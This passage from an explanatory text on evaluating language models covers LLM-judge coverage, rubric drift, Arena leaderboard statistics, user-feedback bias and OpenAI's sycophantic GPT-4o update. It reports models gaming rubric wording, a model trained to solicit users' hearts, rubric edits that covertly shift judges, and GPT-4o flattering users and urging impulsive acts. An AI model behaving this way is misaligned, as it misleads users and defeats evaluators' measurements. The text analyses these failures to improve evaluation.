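The check's 40 verdicts stayed the same, but its coverage fell from 0.80 to 0.53. The drop reveals a weakness in the check only if the revised grades are better than the first ones.

Coverage should be reported separately, because simple agreement can look high when few answers are bad. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of pairs of sentences. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94–95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a model that approved everything would have agreed about 94.5% of the time. The models found 9–20% of the faulty pairs,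 while one person found 47%.

LLM judges can also be stricter than human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the judges confirmed 89–98% of the rubric violations that experts had marked, partly because they failed more answers than the experts did.

EvalGen's results vary with the task. On 100 product descriptions, it chose four checks with a coverage of 0.73, compared with 0.49 for nine checks from an automatic tool that used no human input on which criteria mattered. Both sets had a false failure rate of 0.39. On 84 medical records, both tools had a coverage of only 0.33.

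Evaluators can use the two rates to correct a score. If a share $\theta$ of a model's answers are good, the check passes a share $p = \theta(1-F) + (1-\theta)(1-C)$ of them, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p - (1 - C)}{C - F}$$

Suppose the check in the example passes 690 of 1,000 new answers. The corrected estimate of the share of good answers is 70% with the first grades and 54% with the revised grades. The model and the check are the same in both cases, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from the five marks the developer changed.

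*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the uncorrected pass rate is generally biased, and recommends estimating a judge's error rates from answers that people have also graded. These estimates need more data than a developer is likely to collect in one sitting. With 10 bad answers, a coverage of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.94. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, chosen at random and kept separate from the data used to tune the judge. It also recommends applying a correction even when the judge seems to agree well with people.

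EvalGen's report card doesn't meet this standard, because it compares the checks with the same grades that EvalGen used to choose them. EvalGen also doesn't sample answers at random. It alternates between answers that look bad and answers that look good according to its checks. Too many of the bad answers in the sample are therefore likely to be ones the checks already catch, which makes coverage look better than it is.

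*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when the human grades contain errors, a judge's estimated error rates describe its agreement with a particular grader, not how often it is right. Criteria drift makes this problem worse because the grader's early and late marks may follow different rules.

### Learning or overfitting

The developer who changed five marks may have noticed a real fault. But people can also overfit their criteria, adapting them so closely to a few answers that they don't suit others. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, which compares the criteria people write before and after reading a model's answers.

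The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant wrote criteria for three tasks, such as recommending a breakfast or giving a hint on an algebra problem. They then read three answers to each task and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

Some of the changes look like learning. One dietitian added a criterion banning the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. The criterion draws on professional knowledge and would apply to any model's answers, and reading this one only showed the dietitian that it was necessary.

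Other changes followed the answers more closely. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they read any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. After reading an answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, one dietitian added a rule that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. Experts, lay users and models all added criteria for features that the answers already had, such as headings and lists. They may have learned that layout matters, or they may have copied the same examples. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone read the same three answers to each task.

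It is also hard to tell whether people stopped caring about anything after reading the answers. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking follow-up questions beforehand and 0.6 afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that reading the answers may have narrowed people's attention. But the second figure counts only new or revised criteria, so the dietitians may have been satisfied with the criteria they had already written.

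The risk of overfitting seems greatest when a model writes the criteria. The models' criteria mostly described what the answers contained and didn't cover what was missing. One model's criteria required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term. A model that writes criteria this way could turn another model's mistake into a requirement. However, these models were from 2024 and had very simple instructions, and newer ones may do better.

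Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any answers, then return later to look for errors and omissions. But one EvalGen user wanted a rule that everyone must look at 20 answers first. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) also favours starting from the answers, and describes Attune, a tool that helps people derive criteria from them. A reasonable compromise is to write a first list without seeing the answers and keep it alongside a dated record of later changes. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable grades, so the best order is still unknown.

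### Regrading answers blind

An experiment could help distinguish learning from overfitting. Evaluators would keep both the old and the new rubric, and collect fresh answers from the original model and several others. People who took no part in the revision would grade these answers with a randomly assigned rubric, without knowing whether it was the old or the new one. A separate group of experts would judge the same answers without a rubric. For contract summaries, evaluators might also record how often a lawyer had to correct each one.

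If the revision reflects learning, grades based on the new rubric should match the experts' judgments better than grades based on the old one, even for models whose answers nobody saw during the revision. If it reflects overfitting, the new rubric should do better on the old answers but lose most of its advantage on fresh ones. If the two rubrics match expert opinion equally well but pass different numbers of answers, the people who revised the rubric probably just want something different. For example, regrading can't settle whether all the entities from a tweet must be proper nouns or only most of them, because that depends on what the list is for.

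The experts' standards may also change during the experiment. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found good evidence of such a change on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The study analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters judged both answers bad in 17.1% of these votes, and for the same pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, so new, stricter voters weren't the only cause.

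Voters on the site write their own prompts, so they judged new answers each time. Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty, but people may still have asked harder questions in ways the data don't capture. Regrading stored answers avoids this problem. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used unchanged control ideas to correct for a shift in people's ratings between two rounds.

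Evaluators can do the same by mixing old answers with new ones and hiding their dates. Suppose graders accepted 70% of a model's answers in March. In September, they accept 60% of those same answers and 68% of a new model's answers to the same questions. Comparing 70% with 68% would make the new model look slightly worse, but the September grades, which all follow the same standard, put it 8 points ahead. The stored answers serve much the same purpose as anchor items. Because people grade them, they still work if the questions leak, as long as the graders don't recognise the answers.

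### Rubrics that a program revises

Programs can now revise rubrics with little or no human involvement. The quality of the revised rubrics depends largely on how the program checks whether a revision is an improvement.

The most direct way to revise grading criteria is to compare the judge's verdicts with existing labels. In *AutoRefine* (2026), a model reads each disagreement between a judge and the label on a code change, then proposes edits to the judge's instructions. Each new reason to fail an answer must come with a reason to pass one, which keeps the judge from becoming steadily stricter. The method selects the version that does best on separate labelled data, which guards against overfitting to the first set of examples. However, it assumes the labels are correct, so if the people who wrote them have since changed their minds, the revised instructions will reproduce an outdated standard.

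A program can revise criteria without labels by looking for those on which several LLM judges disagree and rewriting them more clearly. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with five judges. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose from about 0.58 to 0.65 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (a difference of −0.007, with a 95% interval of −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and everyday dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The revision therefore made grading more reliable in one case out of three, and there was no sign that it made grading more valid.

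Dropping the disputed criteria worked better in *CalibratedRubric* (2026), where agreement with human labels on one benchmark rose from 0.604 to 0.743. But the remaining rubric covers less. If judges disagree about whether legal advice is sound but agree about whether it has headings, this method could leave a rubric that mostly measures layout.

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test each proposed criterion on two pairs of answers written for the purpose. In each pair, one answer meets the criterion and the other doesn't. Their program keeps the criterion only if another model prefers the answer that meets it in both pairs. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is that an answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. The program first writes an answer that does this, then removes the steps, which leaves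 only "29". The answer with the steps looks better, so the criterion seems useful. The program then writes the best answer it can without two steps, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", and edits it to add them. The second step adds nothing, so the program rejects the criterion.

Rubrics built this way identified the better of two answers 79.2% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 71.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. This is stronger evidence of improvement than agreement among judges, because the test sets already specified which answer was better. Most of the gain came in the early rounds, after which accuracy levelled off while the rubrics kept getting longer. The method relies on a model to compare the answers, and Yang and colleagues warn that the model may misjudge work it can't verify, such as complex code.

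A related experiment suggests that reading a revised rubric is a poor way to check it. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked models which version was better. For rubrics about medical conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when it read only the rubrics and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version. People might be better than the model at judging rubrics by reading them, but they would probably still benefit from seeing answers that the new version favours.

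Revising a grading criterion may also change a judge's verdicts less than evaluators expect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria while keeping the answers the same. The judges should have reversed their verdicts every time, but did so in only 16.8% of cases in one set and 32.2% in another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. Evaluators therefore need to check that the judge grades differently after they change a criterion.

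### When the wording stays the same

Grading can also change when nobody edits the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives three causes of this in training, where a model learns to produce answers that score well on a rubric. The answers may improve, so that "factual accuracy" depends on small details instead of obvious mistakes. The model may learn to satisfy the rubric's wording but not its intent, for instance by stating that it has checked its facts. The judge may also change, as when a company updates the model behind it.

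To detect such changes, Shan and Shao propose scoring a fixed set of answers repeatedly and calculating

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

where $s_0$ are the original scores on one criterion and $s_t$ are the scores at a later time $t$. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated this measure, and it has two clear gaps. If the judge lowers every score by one point, the correlation is still 1 and the measured drift is 0. This could easily happen in practice. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced policy change by telling a judge to choose the lower score whenever it is torn between two. Evaluators would need to track the average score as well as the correlation.

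The measure also can't detect the first two causes on their own. An unchanged judge will give unchanged answers nearly the same scores, even if a newer model has learned to exploit the wording. To find that out, people also have to grade some of the newer model's answers.

Fresh human grades also matter when people revise a rubric deliberately. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a natural-looking edit to a rubric can pass validation on one set of data and still shift an LLM judge's preferences on other kinds of request. For example, a rubric checked only on requests for general advice needs a separate check before a judge uses it to grade answers about safety.

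## Rankings built from users' votes

Collecting new human grades is expensive when somebody has to write a rubric and pay people to apply it. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, needs neither a rubric nor paid graders. Visitors use language models for free and say which of two answers they prefer. By May 2025 they had cast over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025). The site was called LMArena at the time and became Arena in January 2026.

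On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. It doesn't count votes cast after that, so a company's reputation shouldn't affect the result.

### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating $R$. The chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

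$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The 400 follows the convention of Elo ratings, best known from chess. A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or 64%, of votes, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. The formula is the simplest one in item response theory, in different units and with the opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty.

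A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each model. The ratings also predict results for pairs of models that users never compared. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. That prediction can fail if users compared A and B mostly on poems and B and C mostly on code. Adding 100 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating can't show that a model is good enough for a particular job.

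Voting avoids some of the faults of fixed benchmarks. Visitors keep writing new prompts, scores have no maximum, and the person who asked the question judges the answers. Chen and colleagues found that voters on the site had become harder to please. This should distort the ranking less than it would a pass rate, because a stricter voter is stricter with both answers.

Many of the prompts are repeats, though. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examining about 197,000 prompts that it had sent to their own models. About 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena now limits how many votes it counts on very common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes.

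### What a vote measures

A vote shows which of two answers a person preferred after reading both. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One model gives a confident, neatly organised "yes" and the other a hesitant "no", which is correct. Someone who needs to ask this probably can't tell which answer is right, and may vote for the confident one. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites research suggesting that human ratings give too little weight to factual errors and favour assertive answers.

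Preference can also differ from usefulness, because people usually vote before they have used the answer, for example by cooking a recipe or sending a letter. Votes measure very directly how much people like an answer when they read it, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is accurate or helps people get things done.

Developers can also optimize a model specifically for human preference. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly available version to the site.

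### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters tend to favour longer, more heavily formatted answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent measured this in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), using about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other features of style, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. An answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied had 17% higher odds.

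Odds that are 11% higher raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%. That hardly matters for a single vote, but a model that always had this advantage would gain about 18 rating points, which could move it several places where ratings are close.

The usual correction, called style control, adds differences in style to the formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\Big(\beta_i - \beta_j + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\Big)$$

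Here $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the ratings on a different scale, $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ the first answer has, $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The ratings then estimate how often each model would win if the two answers had the same style. Arena's version adjusts for length, headings, list items and bold text. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that this version has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

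When Zilinskas and colleagues corrected the ranking for all their measures of style, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, used a lot of formatting and fell 48 places.

The ranking corrected for style is not clearly better. A longer answer may win because it covers more, and headings may help people find what they need, so the correction can remove credit for real quality as well as for decoration. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no good evidence that the corrected one measures capability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side. The correction also misses any feature that nobody has measured, such as flattery. The effects of style also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to uncorrected ratings for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

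Another approach is to change how people vote. *SocialArena* (2026) gave its raters detailed criteria and made them justify every choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. But the answers were short role-play texts with little formatting, so length may have had less chance to affect the raters' choices.

### Whose preferences count

Arena's visitors choose to take part, and Singh and colleagues think software developers are overrepresented among them. A released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mentioned Chaucer.

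Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, built a voting system with a more representative sample. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match the census. Whether census weights are appropriate depends on who will use the model. Each participant sent at least three messages to a pair of models, then compared them on four qualities and overall.

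Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. Rankings from a site with mostly young visitors could therefore be a poor guide to which model an older person would like. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found disagreement between groups in Arena votes too.

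This design addresses the objections that Arena's voters are unrepresentative and that they judge too quickly. Asking about separate qualities also reveals differences that a single vote would miss. For example, Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on every quality. It may have been the best at each, or people who liked it may have rated it highly on everything, as raters did in the teacher study that Campbell and Fiske discussed.

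But a representative sample doesn't make voters better at spotting errors. When Petrova and colleagues asked voters which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which model was better overall. The models may have been equally safe, or ordinary conversations may give people little evidence about safety.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

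Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models who had made them, and identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google. A developer could look at all its results and publish only the best.

If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if the versions are identical. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200. With $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of ten such scores is, by chance alone, an average of 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the developer can expect to publish about 1,210. With 1,000 votes per copy, the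 figure would be about 1,217. If the winning copy were tested again, its new score would average 1,200.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* became known for a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions. That figure is in its summary of findings, but the main text of the revised paper gives about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena replied that these gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. Arena's own simulation, with identical versions, gave about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and the error shrinks as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case, so the two sides are fairly close on the effect of luck.

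They disagree more about versions that really differ. If the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and each gets 3,000 votes, the highest score will be about 32 points above the average version. About 29 of those points come from real differences between the versions and only 3 from luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

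That seems statistically right, but the 29 points reflect only the preference of Arena's voters for that version, which may just be the chattiest. A rival that enters only one model has less chance to match their taste.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site itself. Two identical copies of one of their models scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap. The gap is therefore consistent with chance, but this also means chance alone can move a model several places in the ranking.

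The audit's other main criticism is unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. To test the effect of such data, they trained a small model on different mixtures and compared it with another model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the small model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU didn't improve. Arena objected that an LLM judge grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. The objection is fair, but a large gain on Arena's kind of prompt and none on MMLU is what one would expect from optimising for a particular test.

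Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Eight of the audit's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Arena has sold evaluations to AI developers since September 2025, and investors have valued it at $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026).

### What Arena changed

Arena has since adopted some of the audit's suggestions. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while only 47 were officially listed as retired. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to votes on pairs of models that are often matched. Since September 2025, a model that was tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label after release until it has enough new votes.

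New votes are a good way to reduce errors caused by luck. If 1,000 early votes overstate a rating by 17 points and Arena adds 3,000 new ones, the error falls to about 4 points. But new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that voters like best, because the new voters will probably like it too.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions, get the results privately and withdraw a model before testing ends. Any developer may do this, subject to capacity, but large companies have more versions to test. Publishing the number of versions alongside each score would at least let readers judge how much selection took place.

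### How two votes can decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In a set of 57,477 older votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote moves a rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the formula's prediction. A model that loses to an equal falls 0.5 wins short of its prediction, while one that loses to a model it was predicted to beat 95% of the time falls 0.95 short.

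Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never change which model came first. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 games would change the top team in a similar ranking of the NBA. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied, so nobody should have treated their order as important. It doesn't suggest that a model ranked far below them, such as the one in 43rd place, might be the best.

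MT-bench, in which experts compared answers to 80 prepared questions, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top-ranked model. They credit the experts and the careful questions, but MT-bench also had only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the ranking more stable. They suggest that voting sites ask people how confident they are and filter out prompts that don't help distinguish between models.

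Deliberate manipulation is a more serious threat than a few odd votes. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change the top ranks. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

### Separate rankings for different prompts

An overall rating also depends on what people happen to ask, just as an MMLU score depends on how many of its questions are about law. On Arena, the mix of prompts can change while the models stay the same. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These chats included longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena also found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It added a term to the formula for each bias, much as it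 does for style. Those terms should make the rating more accurate, but the new mix of prompts partly changes what it measures.

In November 2025, Arena addressed this problem more directly by introducing leaderboards for eight occupational fields, including legal and government work, and a separate one for expert-level prompts. A law firm can look at votes on questions closer to its own, but it still can't tell whether the voters knew any law, because Arena selects expert prompts by their depth and specificity, not by who wrote them.

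Narrower rankings are also less precise. Only 5.5% of prompts count as expert-level, so a model with 20,000 votes overall might have about 1,100 in that category. The standard error of its rating would rise from about 2.5 points to 10.5, and many of the differences between leading models would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

Arena no longer relies on votes alone to rank agents, which carry out longer tasks. A leaderboard it launched in June 2026 also uses what people do during a session, such as downloading a file the agent made or asking it to try again.

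## Ratings and reports from people using a deployed model

A company that runs a chatbot can collect similar evidence from all its users. Most users want to get something done, and they usually see one answer instead of two to compare. The company can invite ratings of answers, watch how users behave, give different groups different versions of the model (an A/B test), or ask users what they wanted and whether they got it.

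| Signal | Who responds | What is missing | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The few who choose to click | The user's goal, and everyone else's opinion | How much people like an answer when they read it |
| Behaviour, such as rephrasing a request or leaving | Everyone, without being asked | The reason for the behaviour | Trouble in a conversation |
| A/B test | Everyone in the test, though only a few may rate answers | Anything the chosen outcome doesn't cover | The effect of a change on that outcome |
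| Report of the goal and the result | Volunteers willing to fill in a form | Unreported conversations, and errors the user didn't notice | Success at the user's own task |

Users' behaviour provides evidence about more people than ratings or reports do, but it is often ambiguous. Someone who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or may have given up.

### Who clicks

People rate very few answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant and found that they rated only 0.6% of turns in their conversations. Users of Meta's chatbot can give an answer a heart, and in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of answers get one.

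A low response rate would do little harm if satisfied and dissatisfied people were equally likely to respond. If they aren't, the share of ratings that are positive is

$$\frac{s\,r_1}{s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_0}$$

where $s$ is the share of answers that satisfied the user, $r_1$ is how often satisfied users rate an answer, and $r_0$ is how often dissatisfied users do. Suppose a chatbot satisfies people 80% of the time, and 1% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users click. Then $0.008/0.012$, or 67%, of the ratings are positive. A new version satisfies people only 70% of the time, but its warmer tone prompts 2% of satisfied users to click. Now $0.014/0.020$, or 70%, of the ratings are positive. The average rating has gone up although the chatbot has got worse.

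Collecting more ratings at the same response rates would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. An A/B test wouldn't remove the bias either, because random assignment balances who sees each version but not who rates it.

Feedback from users can be biased in either direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reports that 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 were thumbs-up, and warns that the people who click are a self-selected group. Among Google's developers, by contrast, about seven typed messages sounded negative for every one that sounded positive. The products and users differ, and so do the reasons for responding. Nam and colleagues suggest that people often have to point out a fault to get a better answer, whereas praise is optional.

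Asking everyone for feedback makes it possible to estimate user satisfaction much more precisely. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of a genomics assistant in which feedback was part of the procedure, and participants submitted it 96 times for 111 conversations. If ratings cover 86% of cases and 90% of them are positive, the true share of satisfied users must lie between 77% and 91%, whatever the others thought. If ratings cover 0.6% of cases and the same proportion are positive, the range is 0.5% to 99.9%.

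### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Researchers can also infer what people thought of an answer from what they type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the tone of each message that followed an answer, after removing pasted error messages, which tend to look negative. This gave them a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many turns as the ratings covered. The labels matched those of two human readers 75% of the time. Developers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to keep using the assistant (a correlation of 0.15).

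Agreement about tone doesn't establish that the writer was dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the later messages followed such an answer. A detector's score is roughly the share of its flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random flagging would score 17.8%, and the best detector scored about 33%. One detector scored 33.1% when given only the user's message and 32.0% when given only the chatbot's answer, so the user's reaction added little. The dataset is small and a better detector may exist, but many dissatisfied people evidently continue without complaining.

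Praise can also be misleading. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two public collections of chats and found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with a request it should have refused. Han and colleagues had a similar problem at Meta, where a program trained to predict users' heart reactions sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals.

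The content of users' complaints may be more useful than their frequency. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. But when only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, an LLM judge preferred it just 34% of the time.

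Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed poorly with a human check (0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The results are firmer for answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, where agreement was 0.81. On those answers, the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, but the judge preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. A developer who relies on an LLM judge could discard a real correction.

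Some complaints add a requirement rather than reveal a fault, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

### More hearts in an A/B test

An A/B test is the best of these methods for measuring the effects of a change to the model, but its usefulness depends on the outcome it tracks. Han and colleagues trained versions of a model partly to earn hearts from users, then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to different versions. The version trained most strongly for hearts got 28% more of them than the baseline. If about 100 in every 100,000 baseline answers get a heart, that is 28 more, and the test doesn't measure how people felt about the remaining answers.

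The same version did worse on Meta's own measures of helpfulness and safety. Training too strongly for hearts could also make a model keep ending its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The test is good evidence that the training caused more hearts, but weak evidence that it improved the answers.

Han and colleagues chose hearts because, among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That relation was measured on models that had not been trained to earn hearts, so it may not hold for a model that has learned to ask users for them.

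### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several such signals score the answers a model writes during part of its training, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

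Before the launch, results on offline tests, which use prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems, but none of the tests required for deployment measured it. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' impressions.

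The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had shaped the model. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should get more of them, whether by being more useful or by flattering people. Users who enjoy flattery will probably also prefer the flattering response in side-by-side comparisons.

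Suppose, using invented figures, that an update that is really better has a 90% chance of doing well in the test, and one that is merely flattering has an 80% chance. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a good result raises the probability that the update is better from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 10% of better updates and 50% of flattering ones. Their unease would lower the probability to about 18%. Testers' vague impressions can be stronger evidence than a large test when a flattering update would probably do well in the test too.

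OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, gives no figures, and says memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse too. It still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy is more likely when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, which is always true of thumbs ratings.

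### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to expert testers, sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

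The clearest progress is in testing for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5's answers to free users than in GPT-4o's, and 75% less common in answers to paying users. These figures come from a random sample of answers, so they don't depend on which users chose to give ratings.

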